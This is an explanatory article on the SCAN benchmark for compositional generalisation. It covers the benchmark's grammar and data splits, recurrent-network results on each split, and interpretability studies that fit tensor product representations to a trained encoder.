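# How small recurrent networks carry out composed instructions in the SCAN benchmark

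## The SCAN task and what it means to look inside a network that solves it

SCAN is an artificial language of short commands, such as "jump left twice", each of which has exactly one correct translation into a sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built it as a simplified version of an earlier set of navigation tasks. They used it to test recurrent neural networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time, for systematic compositionality. This is the ability that lets a person who knows the word "twice" understand "dax twice" as soon as they learn the new verb "dax". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability, and researchers have debated the claim since. Recurrent networks learn SCAN almost perfectly from a random sample of commands but fail on some kinds of new combination, so both sides can find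 support in the results. The language is also small enough to write down in full, so researchers can compare a network's internal activity with the exact rules that generate the right answers.

### The commands and their meaning

The vocabulary has 13 words. The movement verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" stand for the actions WALK, LOOK, RUN and JUMP. The word "turn" needs a direction, and "turn left" and "turn right" stand for LTURN and RTURN, making six actions in total. The remaining words modify a phrase or join two phrases.

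| Pattern | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| left, right | One turn before the action | "jump left": LTURN JUMP |
| opposite | Two turns before the action | "jump opposite left": LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| around | A turn and the action, four times over | "jump around left": LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| twice, thrice | Repetition of the phrase | "jump thrice": JUMP JUMP JUMP |
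| and | The first phrase, then the second | "jump and walk": JUMP WALK |
| after | The second phrase, then the first | "jump after walk": WALK JUMP |

When "turn" replaces the movement verb, the output contains only turns, so "turn opposite left" means LTURN LTURN and "turn around left" means four LTURNs.

The size of the language follows from these patterns. Five verbs with two directions give 10 directed phrases. Each can be used as is, with "opposite", or with "around", which makes 30, and the four bare movement verbs bring the total to 34. Each of the 34 can be used alone, with "twice", or with "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands.

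The grammar has no recursion, meaning that no rule can apply inside its own result. A command therefore has at most one "and" or "after", and at most nine words. Scope is also unambiguous. "Twice" covers only its own side of the conjunction, so "walk and jump twice" means one WALK and two JUMPs.

Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, illustrate their analysis with one of the longest cases, "walk around right thrice after jump around left thrice". The word "after" reverses the order, so the jumping comes first. "Jump around left" is LTURN JUMP four times, or 8 actions, and "thrice" turns that into 24. "Walk around right thrice" gives another 24 in the same way, with RTURN and WALK. The full sequence has 48 actions, the most that any SCAN command requires:

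```
 1–8    LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP
 9–16   LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP
17–24   LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP
25–32   RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK
33–40   RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK
41–48   RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK
```

The command has two subtasks, meaning parts that each produce one unbroken stretch of actions. The boundary between them falls after action 24, where the output changes from JUMP to RTURN. All but 102 of the 20,910 commands have such a boundary.

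This example also shows why a network needs memory to solve SCAN. The first subtask contains twelve JUMPs, and the correct next action is LTURN after each of the first eleven and RTURN after the twelfth. The latest action is JUMP in every case, so the network must also keep track of how far the sequence has come and what remains to be done.

### Recurrent networks, encoders and decoders

In a recurrent network that memory is the hidden state, a list of numbers with one entry for each unit. In the notation of *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026), the network updates it at every step by

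$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ the hidden state from the step before and $f$ a function that stays the same from step to step. One simple choice of $f$ is

$$h_t = \max\{A h_{t-1} + B x_t,\ 0\}.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ contain the weights that training adjusts. They mix the old state with the new input, and the maximum then replaces every negative entry with zero. A unit that does this is called a ReLU unit. Without the maximum, the update would be linear, so each new entry would be a fixed weighted sum of old entries and inputs.

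Nine words can call for 48 actions, so inputs and outputs do not pair off one to one. Lake and Baroni therefore used two recurrent networks with separate weights. The encoder takes in the command word by word,

$$h_t = f_E(h_{t-1}, w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is a learned vector for word number $t$. Its hidden state after the last word, $h_T$, becomes the starting state $g_0$ of the decoder, which produces the actions:

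$$g_t = f_D(g_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action, again as a vector. At each step, a final layer converts $g_t$ into a probability for every possible action, and the decoder emits the most probable one, stopping after it emits an end marker. In this basic design, the encoder passes only $h_T$ to the decoder. All the decoder's information about the command must fit into that one vector, so it is the obvious place to look for a representation of the whole command.

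Training consists of showing the network a command, comparing its actions with the correct ones and adjusting the weights of the encoder and decoder to reduce the error. Lake and Baroni did this 100,000 times per network. Half of the time they fed the decoder the correct previous action, and the other half the action it had just produced. Brenner and Koppe let their decoder run freely from the encoder's final state. Under the usual scoring, an answer counts as correct only if the entire action sequence matches.

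The SCAN literature uses several versions of the update function:

- The simple recurrent network computes its new state in a single nonlinear step, and it is hard to train over long stretches because the error signal tends to vanish or explode on its way back through the steps.
- The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory cell, with learned gates that control how much the cell takes in, keeps and passes on.
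- The gated recurrent unit (GRU) also has learned gates, but fewer of them and no separate cell.
- Attention is an addition to any of these: at each step it gives the decoder a weighted sum of all the encoder's hidden states, so $h_T$ is no longer the only route for information.

All these networks are small by present standards. Lake and Baroni tried one or two layers of 25 to 400 units each. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues analysed a GRU with a single layer of 100 units in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019). Brenner and Koppe gave their encoder and decoder 128 units each.

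### Training and test commands

What we can learn about a network from a correct answer depends on which commands were in its training set. Lake and Baroni split SCAN in several ways, and *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) lists the exact sizes of the first four splits below.

| Split | Training | Test | Commands in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
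| Random ("simple") | 16,728 | 4,182 | A random fifth of all commands |
| Length | 16,990 | 3,920 | All commands with more than 22 actions |
| Add-jump | 14,670 | 7,706 | All commands that combine "jump" with other words |
| Turn-left | 21,890 | 1,208 | All commands that combine "turn left" with other words |
| Maximum compound divergence | about 8,000 | about 1,000 | Commands whose rule combinations differ as much as possible from those in training |

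The random split is the mildest. Each of the 102 phrases occurs in 407 commands, so after a random fifth are removed, it still occurs in roughly 325 training commands. Most test commands are new pairings of phrases the network has practised many times. Soulos and colleagues trained the networks they analysed on this split, as did Brenner and Koppe, so their findings describe how networks handle new pairings of familiar phrases.

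The other splits are systematic, meaning that they hold out a whole kind of combination. To pass, a network must apply a known rule to a known word in a kind of setting that was not in its training data. This is called systematic generalisation. The length split tests longer outputs. Training commands produce at most 22 actions, while test commands, including the 48-action command above, produce 24 to 48 (no command produces exactly 23). Every word and modifier in the test set also appears in the training set.

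Add-jump comes closest to the "dax" example. The training set contains "jump" only as a complete command, along with every command that does not contain the word. The network then has to carry out "jump twice", "jump around left after walk" and every other command that combines "jump" with other words. The turn-left split does the same with "turn left", but keeps "turn opposite left" and "turn around left" in the training set.

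For both of these splits, the training and test sizes add up to more than 20,910 because the training set repeats the lone command. Lake and Baroni repeated it until it made up about a tenth of all training examples, to make sure the network learned it well. The grammar generates 13,203 commands without the word "jump", so the other 1,467 of the 14,670 training examples are copies of "jump".

The two splits give the network different evidence during training. In the turn-left split, the action LTURN still appears in many contexts, since "walk left" and "run around left" both produce it. In the add-jump split, the action JUMP appears only as the answer to "jump".

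Each of these tests covers one kind of novelty that its designers thought important. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general method. They regenerated SCAN from 38 rules and recorded which rules produced each command. They called the individual rules "atoms" and the ways rules combine "compounds". A search procedure then builds the training and test sets one command at a time, keeping atoms about equally frequent in both sets while making the frequencies of compounds as different as it can.

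The result is a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) describes such splits as both fair and challenging because the rules are equally familiar in training and test, and only their combinations are new. Keysers and colleagues measure compound divergence on a scale from 0 (identical distributions of compounds) to 1 (no overlap). Their random split of SCAN scores about 0.05, their version of the length split 0.44, and their three MCD splits about 0.73 to 0.74.

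### Evidence about the inside of a network

A score on any of these splits measures behaviour. Two networks with the same score could compute their answers in quite different ways, and researchers have to examine the hidden state to tell these apart. They can look for correlations between its activity and the task, train a classifier to read information out of it, or change it directly and observe the effect. These methods support conclusions of different strength.

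Finding a correlation requires only recording the units while the network runs. Brenner and Koppe aligned the activity of four decoder units to the moment when one subtask gives way to the next. They computed how often each unit was positive shortly before and after that moment across all SCAN sequences. A unit whose sign regularly changes there is a candidate for the mechanism behind the switch, but it could also change without helping to cause the switch. In the 48-action example, the turning direction changes from left to right at the same step, so a unit that only tracks turning direction would change there too.

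A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network, trained to test whether the network's vectors contain a particular piece of information. For example, an analyst could collect the encoder's final vectors for thousands of commands, label each vector by whether the command contained "after", and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on commands it was not trained on, the vectors contain that information. Soulos and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence that the network uses the information, and they cite cases in which networks give wrong answers even though the information they need is present.

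A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, by Csordás, Potts and colleagues, reports that gated recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence encode the item at each position by the order of magnitude of the activity. A probe that searches for one direction per item, as most analysts would, could miss this code altogether.

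An intervention changes the hidden state and then lets the network continue running. Suppose an analyst thinks that one component of the encoder's vector stands for "jump" in one half of the command. The analyst subtracts that component, adds the matching one for "walk" and gives the edited vector to the decoder. If the hypothesis is right, WALK should replace JUMP in that half and every other action should stay the same. Soulos and colleagues tested their account of SCAN with edits of this sort. Because only the vector has changed, any difference in the actions must come from the edit. Recordings and probes can't establish this causal link. However, the edited vector may be unlike any that a real command would produce, and the decoder's response may then be a poor guide to how it normally works. This is less of a concern when the analyst predicted the new action sequence exactly.

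Researchers have used these kinds of evidence, as well as behaviour, to develop three accounts of how recurrent networks handle SCAN. Lake and Baroni infer from the pattern of successes and failures that the networks join familiar pieces without having learned the rules. Soulos and colleagues hold that the encoder's vector closely approximates a symbolic structure that pairs each word with a role in the command. Brenner and Koppe describe a network that follows one simple linear rule at a time and switches to another when the task requires it, for example at the boundary between two subtasks.

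## The view that recurrent networks join familiar pieces without learning the rules

A system that had learned SCAN's rules would treat "twice" as a function. In the notation of Lake and Baroni, it would hold something like

$$\text{translate}(x\ \text{twice}) = \text{translate}(x)\ \text{translate}(x),$$

where $x$ can be any phrase of the right kind. After learning that "jump" means JUMP, such a system would need no examples of "jump twice". Its success would also be all-or-nothing, because a rule with a variable in it works for every verb or for none. In 2018 Lake and Baroni found a different pattern. Their networks carried out almost any new command that resembled the training commands, failed on most commands that differed from them systematically, and improved only by degrees with extra examples.

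Lake and Baroni attributed the successes to "mix-and-match" strategies, which recombine stretches of familiar commands. Baroni (2019) stated this view most generally in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*. He argued that a network can be productive, meaning it can handle an open-ended supply of new expressions, without applying any rule systematically.

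### Near-perfect scores on the random split

Lake and Baroni tested 180 architectures, covering every combination of three kinds of recurrent network (simple, LSTM and GRU), attention or none, one or two layers, five layer sizes and three rates of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. They trained each architecture five times from different random starting weights, with 100,000 training trials per run. For every test they reported results for the architecture that did best on that test and for the one that did best overall, an LSTM without attention that had two layers of 200 units. Reporting the best results would, if anything, overstate how well these networks perform, so a poor choice of size or type is unlikely to explain a low score.

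On the random split, the best architecture got 99.8% of the test commands right, and the overall-best LSTM got 99.7%. Lake and Baroni then shrank the training set for that LSTM while keeping the number of trials the same. It got about 5% of new commands right when trained on 1% of all commands (about 210), about 54% when trained on 2%, and about 93% when trained on 4%.

A score of 93% after fewer than 850 distinct commands is weaker evidence that a network has learned the rules than it seems, because, as Lake and Baroni pointed out, the test requires little. They searched the test set of the 2% experiment for phrases without "and" or "after", such as "jump opposite left twice", that occurred either alone or as half of a longer command. All of these phrases also occurred in the training set, 8 times on average. This is expected, since each phrase appears in 407 commands and 2% of 407 is about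 8. A network could therefore pass by memorizing the translations of 102 phrases and learning two ways to join them, without working out what "around" contributes to "jump around left".

Having the phrases in the training set isn't enough, though. At 1% coverage, only one such phrase was missing and the phrases appeared 4 times on average, yet the network failed on about 95% of new commands. It saw each training command nearly 500 times, so it could reduce its training error by memorising whole commands. Apparently a phrase has to appear with enough different others before the network can use it as a separate piece.

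### Longer action sequences

On the length split, the best result was 20.8%, from a GRU with attention and a single layer of 50 units. The overall-best LSTM scored 13.8%. It succeeded almost only on the shortest test sequences, with a sharp drop in accuracy between 25 and 26 actions, and only on commands of 8 or 9 words. Commands of those lengths had also produced the longest sequences in training, so the network did best on the test commands most like its training commands.

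Some of this failure had little to do with rules. Lake and Baroni tried supplying the correct length by ignoring the decoder's end marker whenever it came too early and taking the decoder's second choice instead, until the sequence was long enough. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so in about two fifths of the test commands its only mistake was stopping too soon. The overall-best LSTM gained much less, reaching 23.6%. Even with this help, the best network's accuracy fell from about 96% on sequences of 24 actions to about 23% on sequences of 48. A system with perfect rules and an unreliable counter could show the same decline, so the length split is weak evidence about whether a network has learned the rules.

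Lake and Baroni also checked whether the decoder was missing correct answers because it commits to one action at a time. In almost every error, the network assigned its own wrong sequence a higher probability than the correct one, so a more thorough search would rarely have helped.

### "Turn left" and "jump"

The contrast between the add-jump and turn-left splits became the best-known result. On turn-left, the best architecture scored 90.3% and the overall-best LSTM 90.0%. On add-jump, the figures were 1.2% and 0.08%. Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to the training data, in which LTURN appears in many contexts and JUMP in only one.

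In the turn-left experiment, Lake and Baroni examined the median run of the overall-best LSTM, which scored high but made 45 errors. All 45 were on commands in which one half was a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands the first command and not the second, and Lake and Baroni took this as a sign that the network had reached its high score without learning the rules.

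In the median add-jump run, the network executed only two of the 7,706 test commands correctly: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". The outputs for both start with a single JUMP, and JUMP also came first in every training example that contained it.

To see why, Lake and Baroni took the encoder's final hidden state for each training command and searched for the states that pointed in the most similar direction. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

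| Command | Nearest training command | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| run | look | 0.73 |
| run twice | look twice | 0.72 |
| jump | run | 0.15 |
| jump twice | walk and walk | 0.19 |

"Run" lay close to "look" and "walk", the verbs that behave like it, but "jump" had no close neighbours. When the same kind of network was trained on the random split, "jump" had neighbours much like those of "run", so the isolation came from the training set.

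If "jump" only appears alone in training, the encoder can give it any vector for which the decoder outputs a single JUMP, and nothing in training pulls that vector towards the one for "walk". The network might then handle "twice" correctly for vectors near those of "walk", "look" and "run", but fail on "jump" because its vector lies too far from them. On this reading, add-jump fails because the network encodes one word badly.

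However, the cosine similarities are correlational evidence. Lake and Baroni did not move the vector for "jump" closer to those of the other verbs and then run the decoder. The decoder had also never produced JUMP after any other action in training, and a better encoder vector might not have been enough to make it do so.

The test also has a fairness problem because, as Baroni acknowledges, a learner that has seen "jump" only in isolation could reasonably conclude that it is a different sort of word from "walk". Lake and Baroni therefore added a few composed "jump" commands to the training set. The architecture that had done best on add-jump reached 38.3% accuracy with 8 of these commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They took the slow improvement as further evidence that the network had not learned the rules, because a network that had learned them should have needed only one example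 of "jump" behaving like a verb.

### Familiar words in unfamiliar combinations

In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) conceded that add-jump may test quick learning of a new word more than composition. They designed tests in which every word is thoroughly familiar and only the combination is new, and ran them on the overall-best LSTM.

Their easiest test held out all commands containing "jump around right", but the training set included "walk around right" and the same pattern with the other verbs. The LSTM scored 98.4%. Their hardest test held out "around right" with all four movement verbs, and the LSTM scored 2.5%. The training set still contained "walk right", "walk around left" and every other pattern, so a learner could have worked out the missing one from the symmetry between left and right.

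These two numbers are more informative about the network than the add-jump result. The first rules out the possibility that the network relied only on memorized phrases, because "jump around right" was not in the training set in any form. The network must have learned something more like a template, "___ around right", with a slot that accepts any familiar verb. The second shows that it did not build this template by combining separate contributions from "around" and "right". Such a template is still a limited rule, so Loula and colleagues' results suggest that the network learned narrower rules than SCAN's, rather than no rules at all.

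Length alone can't explain these failures. The LSTM scored 23.5% when it had to combine the verbs with plain "right", which takes only two actions, even though it had trained on "walk left" and "walk around right". It did better on "opposite right", at 47.6%, although that takes three actions. "Around right" has the same structure but takes eight, so Loula and colleagues suspected that the burden on memory adds to the difficulty. The errors were also inconsistent. The network turned left once in the middle of "walk around right" but carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly.

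Loula and colleagues then tested how much evidence the network needs for a template. About 1,100 commands with one verb in "___ around right" were enough for nearly perfect transfer to "jump". When they added fewer of these commands, accuracy rose gradually with the number added, reaching about 70% with 64 commands and peaking at 512. They concluded that the network was accumulating evidence for specific cases instead of inferring a general rule.

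That last argument has not held up well. Keysers and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LSTM with attention, and it reached 100% after a single added example. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* reports that an LSTM with attention scores 0.0% when "around right" is missing altogether. A jump from 0% to 100% after one example is much closer to the all-or-nothing behaviour that Lake and Baroni expected of a rule. The failure with no examples is the more robust finding, since the slow climb in accuracy seems to depend on the particular network and how it was trained.

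Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested a convolutional network, which processes windows of neighbouring words instead of updating a hidden state word by word. It scored 69.2% on add-jump and 56.7% on "around right". Its errors were spread fairly evenly, whereas they should have clustered on particular words, such as "thrice", if it had learned some rules and missed others. For example, it carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". Dessì and Baroni concluded that a network can generalise considerably without anything like rule-based reasoning. However, a correct procedure running on noisy representations would also be expected to produce scattered errors, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

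### Many new combinations at once

All these tests depend on which examples someone chose to hold out, and some change how often individual rules occur as well as how they are combined. On Keysers and colleagues' measure of the difference in rule frequency, add-jump scores 0.08, while their maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits score 0.02 or less. An unfamiliar word like "jump" therefore can't be the only reason networks fail on the MCD splits.

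Keysers and colleagues found that an LSTM with attention scored 99.9% on a random split and averaged 6.1% across the three MCD splits. They also built a series of splits between these extremes, on which accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a compound divergence of about 0.2 and then fell steadily. More training commands of the same kind would probably not have changed the outcome, because the gains had largely levelled off at about 6,000 commands.

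This is the best evidence that the failures are general. It is much less informative about their cause, because an MCD split changes many combinations at once. The training sequences were also only 63% to 76% as long as the test sequences on average, which brings back some of the length problem. Keysers and colleagues chose the network's settings on a different dataset, of English questions about films and people, so an LSTM with different settings might have done better on SCAN.

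### The reply that SCAN invites shortcuts

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) questioned the benchmark itself. They observed that a SCAN decoder hardly needs information about the actions it has already produced. Each phrase translates into its own block of at most 24 actions, and the blocks follow the order of the command except where "after" requires reordering. A decoder with attention could manage by moving a pointer along the command, translating each phrase in turn and counting the repetitions.

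To test this, they trained the network without the connection that feeds the decoder its own previous action. A GRU with attention still scored 100% on the random split, and its score on turn-left rose from 59.1% to 90.8%. They then reversed the task, so the network had to produce a command from an action sequence. Earlier outputs matter in this version because WALK JUMP can come from "walk and jump" or from "jump after walk", and the choice between "and" and "after" depends on which verb the decoder has already produced. On a random split of the reversed task, the intact GRU scored 99.8% and the one without the connection scored 51.2%.

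Bastings and colleagues concluded that a perfect score on SCAN doesn't imply strong generalisation, which supports Lake and Baroni's caution about the random split. However, the pointer strategy relies on attention. Soulos and colleagues and Brenner and Koppe analysed the hidden states of networks whose decoder starts from a single vector and can't use the strategy in that form. The strategy therefore doesn't explain how those networks produce a command's actions in the right order.

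The same study showed how much the scores depend on training. Lake and Baroni had trained every network for a fixed number of trials. Bastings and colleagues set aside some training commands and used them to decide when to stop. Simple recurrent networks without attention reached 75.6% on the random split, up from below 1.5% in Lake and Baroni's experiments. A GRU with attention got 12.5% on add-jump, about ten times the earlier best, and 58.2% when its training included one composed "jump" command.

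The table below gives the main results in percent. The first column gives the result of the best of Lake and Baroni's 180 architectures on each split. The second gives the results of their best LSTM overall, which Loula and colleagues also used. The GRU results are from Bastings and colleagues, and those for the LSTM with attention are from Keysers and colleagues and from *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*.

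| Test | Best of 180 | LSTM, no attention | GRU with attention | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Length | 20.8 | 13.8 | 18.1 | 14.1 |
| Turn-left | 90.3 | 90.0 | 59.1 | 82.6 |
| Add-jump | 1.2 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| "Jump around right" | – | 98.4 | – | 100.0 |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | – | 47.6 | – | 16.5 |
| Any verb with "right" | – | 23.5 | – | 30.0 |
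| Any verb with "around right" | – | 2.5 | – | 0.0 |
| MCD (mean of three) | – | – | – | 6.1 |

Laboratories report similar scores at the top and bottom of the range but different scores in the middle. Scores can vary a good deal even between runs of the same architecture. The LSTM's scores on "opposite right" had a standard deviation of about 18 points over five runs, so networks that differ only in their starting weights may have learned different solutions.

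These scores are for standard recurrent networks between 2018 and 2020, and were not the limit for neural networks in general. By 2020, *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* listed a specialised system that scored 100% on the add-jump, "around right", length and MCD splits.

### From scores to mechanisms

Each split is used to train a separate network, so the LSTM that fails on add-jump has different weights from the LSTM that succeeds on the random split. Lake and Baroni's cosines show that their hidden states differ too, with "jump" isolated in the add-jump network but close to the other verbs in the random-split network. A failure on a systematic split therefore shows what training tends to find when some combinations are missing, but not how a network trained on all kinds of combination represents "jump", "around" and "left". Later researchers examined the second kind of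 network, which could contain well-separated parts even though training on less varied data fails to produce them.

At least two mechanisms fit the scores about equally well. The network may store templates with a slot for the verb, which would explain why "jump around right" is easy but "around right" is hard when it never appears with any verb in training. Or it may have more general operations that work only on vectors similar to those it trained on, which would explain the isolation of "jump" and the drop in accuracy as compound divergence grows. The two mechanisms should differ in the hidden state. With templates, "around right" should act as one unit, with no separate component for "right" that an analyst could swap for "left". Accuracy on the random split can't distinguish the mechanisms, because both would give nearly 100%.

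Part of the disagreement is about the word "compositional". Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, note that the principle of compositionality describes a language and doesn't specify what must happen inside a system that uses it. Lake and Baroni meant that a system must extract rules and apply them to anything of the right type. Their networks clearly failed that demanding standard, but this doesn't settle whether the networks build their answers from reusable parts.

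Lake and Baroni left the mechanisms behind the networks' successes for future work. In 2019, Baroni described what such work could look like, using the example of a recurrent network trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. Researchers had found that a very small number of units carried the grammatical number of a subject across a long sentence. When they set those units' activity to zero, the network's accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell towards chance.

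## The view that the encoder holds a hidden symbolic structure

Soon after Lake and Baroni published SCAN, Soulos and colleagues looked for such a mechanism inside a network trained on it. In their account, the encoder's final vector is very nearly a sum of word-role pairs, one for each word, with roles such as "last word before 'after'". Nobody designed the network to do this. They tested two predictions of this account, that an analyst can compute the vector from the command without running the encoder, and that an analyst can change one word of the command by changing one part of the vector.

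### Fillers, roles and the outer product

The format they looked for was the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, proposed in 1990 as a way to store symbolic structures in vectors. A filler is an item of content, such as the word "jump", and a role is a place that an item can occupy, such as "first word". Each filler and each role has its own vector. If a network only added up its word vectors, it would lose each word's place, and "walk after jump" would have the same sum as "jump after walk".

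To keep track of each word's place, the scheme binds each filler $f$ to its role $r$ with the outer product $f \otimes r$, a grid of numbers whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $f_i r_j$. The scheme then adds the grids for all the words.

Take the command "jump twice", with some made-up vectors:

$$f_{\text{jump}} = (2, 1), \quad f_{\text{twice}} = (0, 3), \quad r_{\text{first}} = (1, 1), \quad r_{\text{last}} = (1, -1).$$

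The representation of the command is

$$f_{\text{jump}} \otimes r_{\text{first}} + f_{\text{twice}} \otimes r_{\text{last}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two words now overlap in the same four numbers, but neither is lost. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe the step that gets them back, called unbinding. For each role, there is a vector $u$ whose product with that role is 1 and with every other role is 0. Here $u_{\text{first}} = (0.5, 0.5)$, and multiplying the grid by it gives

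$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the vector for "jump". Multiplying by $u_{\text{last}} = (0.5, -0.5)$ gives $(0, 3)$, the vector for "twice". This works whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

Nothing in training makes a network arrange its numbers in this particular grid, so the hypothesis requires only that the hidden state match such a grid after a linear transformation. The analyst writes the grid as a single list, here $(2, 2, 4, -2)$, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get a vector of the same size as the hidden state.

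### Learning the roles from the network

The same group had tried this in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018), using networks that read up to six digits and then repeat them. They chose a role scheme by hand, for example "position counted from the left", and trained the filler vectors, role vectors and $W$ to reproduce the encoder's final vectors as closely as possible. Then they gave the approximation to the network's own decoder, without further training, and measured how often it still produced the right digits, which they called the substitution accuracy.

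The score depended heavily on the scheme. For a GRU that read from left to right, it was above 99% when each role recorded the position from both ends, 87% when each role recorded only the position from the left, and 11% when each recorded only the position from the right. For networks that read and wrote in both directions, none of the six schemes tested worked well. These networks might have used a scheme nobody had thought of, or some other format.

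That is a bigger obstacle for SCAN, where it is hard to guess what the roles should be. Soulos and colleagues built a second network, the Role Learner or ROLE, to find them. For each command, it works as follows:

1. An LSTM reads the words of the command. The one used for SCAN had two layers and read in both directions, so its state at each word can depend on the whole command.
2. From that state, ROLE computes 50 positive weights that add up to 1, one for each role in its dictionary. The word's role vector is the weighted average of the 50 role vectors.
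3. ROLE forms the outer product of the word's filler vector with this role vector, and adds up the results over all words.
4. It multiplies the sum by $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$.

Training changes everything in ROLE to reduce the squared difference between its output and the encoder's vector, while the encoder stays fixed. An additional penalty pushes the 50 weights towards a single 1 and 49 zeros, so that each word gets one definite role. It also discourages two words in a command from sharing a role. If this succeeds, the encoder's vector for a command $S$ with words $s_1, \dots, s_T$ has the approximate formula

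$$e(S) \approx W \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{s_t} \otimes r_{\rho(t)} + b,$$

where $\rho(t)$ is the role that ROLE assigns to word number $t$.

Before turning to SCAN, Soulos and colleagues tested ROLE on two digit encoders they had built from tensor products, so that the true roles were known. ROLE perfectly recovered the left-to-right roles of the first. The second used positions in a tree, and ROLE's approximation worked as well as the encoder itself (98.6%), although its roles only partly matched the true ones. So even an almost perfect substitution score doesn't guarantee that ROLE has found the roles the encoder uses.

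### The fit to a network trained on SCAN

Soulos and colleagues trained a 100-unit GRU that got 98.47% of the test commands right on the random split. They then trained ROLE to approximate the GRU's encoder and measured substitution accuracy for three versions of the approximation. The "continuous" version uses the weighted averages of roles that ROLE computes. The "snapped" version keeps only the role with the largest weight. The "discrete" version takes those single roles as fixed labels and trains new filler vectors, role vectors and $W$ for them. The table also includes the six hand-written schemes.

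| Roles | What determines a word's role | Substitution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, continuous | Weighted mixture chosen by the LSTM | 94.83 |
| Learned, snapped | Largest weight only | 81.71 |
| Learned, discrete | Largest weight only, refitted | 92.44 |
| Neighbouring words | The word before and the word after | 44.00 |
| Bidirectional | Position from both ends | 10.72 |
| Right-to-left | Position from the end | 6.96 |
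| Left-to-right | Position from the start | 6.68 |
| Bag of words | Nothing: all words share one role | 4.52 |
| Tree | Position in a parse tree | 4.31 |

These are averages over three runs. The snapped score varied by about 7 points between runs, and all the others by less than 1.

The positional schemes fail even though a list of words with their positions identifies a command completely. The decoder can use the left-to-right scheme's approximation for only one command in fifteen. Unlike a probe's success, substitution accuracy depends on how the encoder arranges the information as well as on whether the information is present.

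The drop from 94.83% to 81.71% suggests that ROLE stored useful information in the exact mixture of its weights, which a scheme with definite roles shouldn't need to do. The discrete version can't store information this way, so it is a fairer test of symbolic structure. It recovers most of the lost accuracy but still falls 6 points short of the original network.

### The rules behind the roles

ROLE identifies its roles only by number. To find out what they mean, Soulos and colleagues examined its assignments on the training commands and wrote rules that predict them. Their algorithm has 47 conditions and uses only 16 of the 50 available roles. It reproduces ROLE's assignments exactly for 20,642 of the 20,910 commands, or 98.7%, and does equally well on training and test commands.

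Most of the rules concern a word's position within its half of the command. These are the main ones for commands with "after":

| Half of the command | Word | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Before "after" | Last | 8 |
| Before "after" | Second-to-last | 36 |
| Before "after" | First, if neither of the above | 11 |
| Before "after" | Second, if neither of the first two | 3 |
| After "after" | Last | 46 |
| After "after" | Second-to-last | 4 |
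| After "after" | Others | 10 or 17 in most cases |

In "jump around left after walk thrice", for example, "jump" gets role 11, "around" 36, "left" 8, "after" 17, "walk" 4 and "thrice" 46.

Some roles also mark the type of command. Role 30 is used only for the word "and". Role 17 occurs in every command with "after" and in no others. Under the extracted rules, "after" itself takes role 17 in only about a third of these commands. In the rest, a word from the second half of the command takes it, and "after" usually takes role 43.

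Soulos and colleagues suggest that roles based on position may be more efficient than roles such as "direction" or "number of repetitions", because most kinds of word are optional in SCAN but every phrase has a last word. If a phrase contains "twice" or "thrice", that word comes last. A decoder could therefore use a single role to determine whether to repeat anything.

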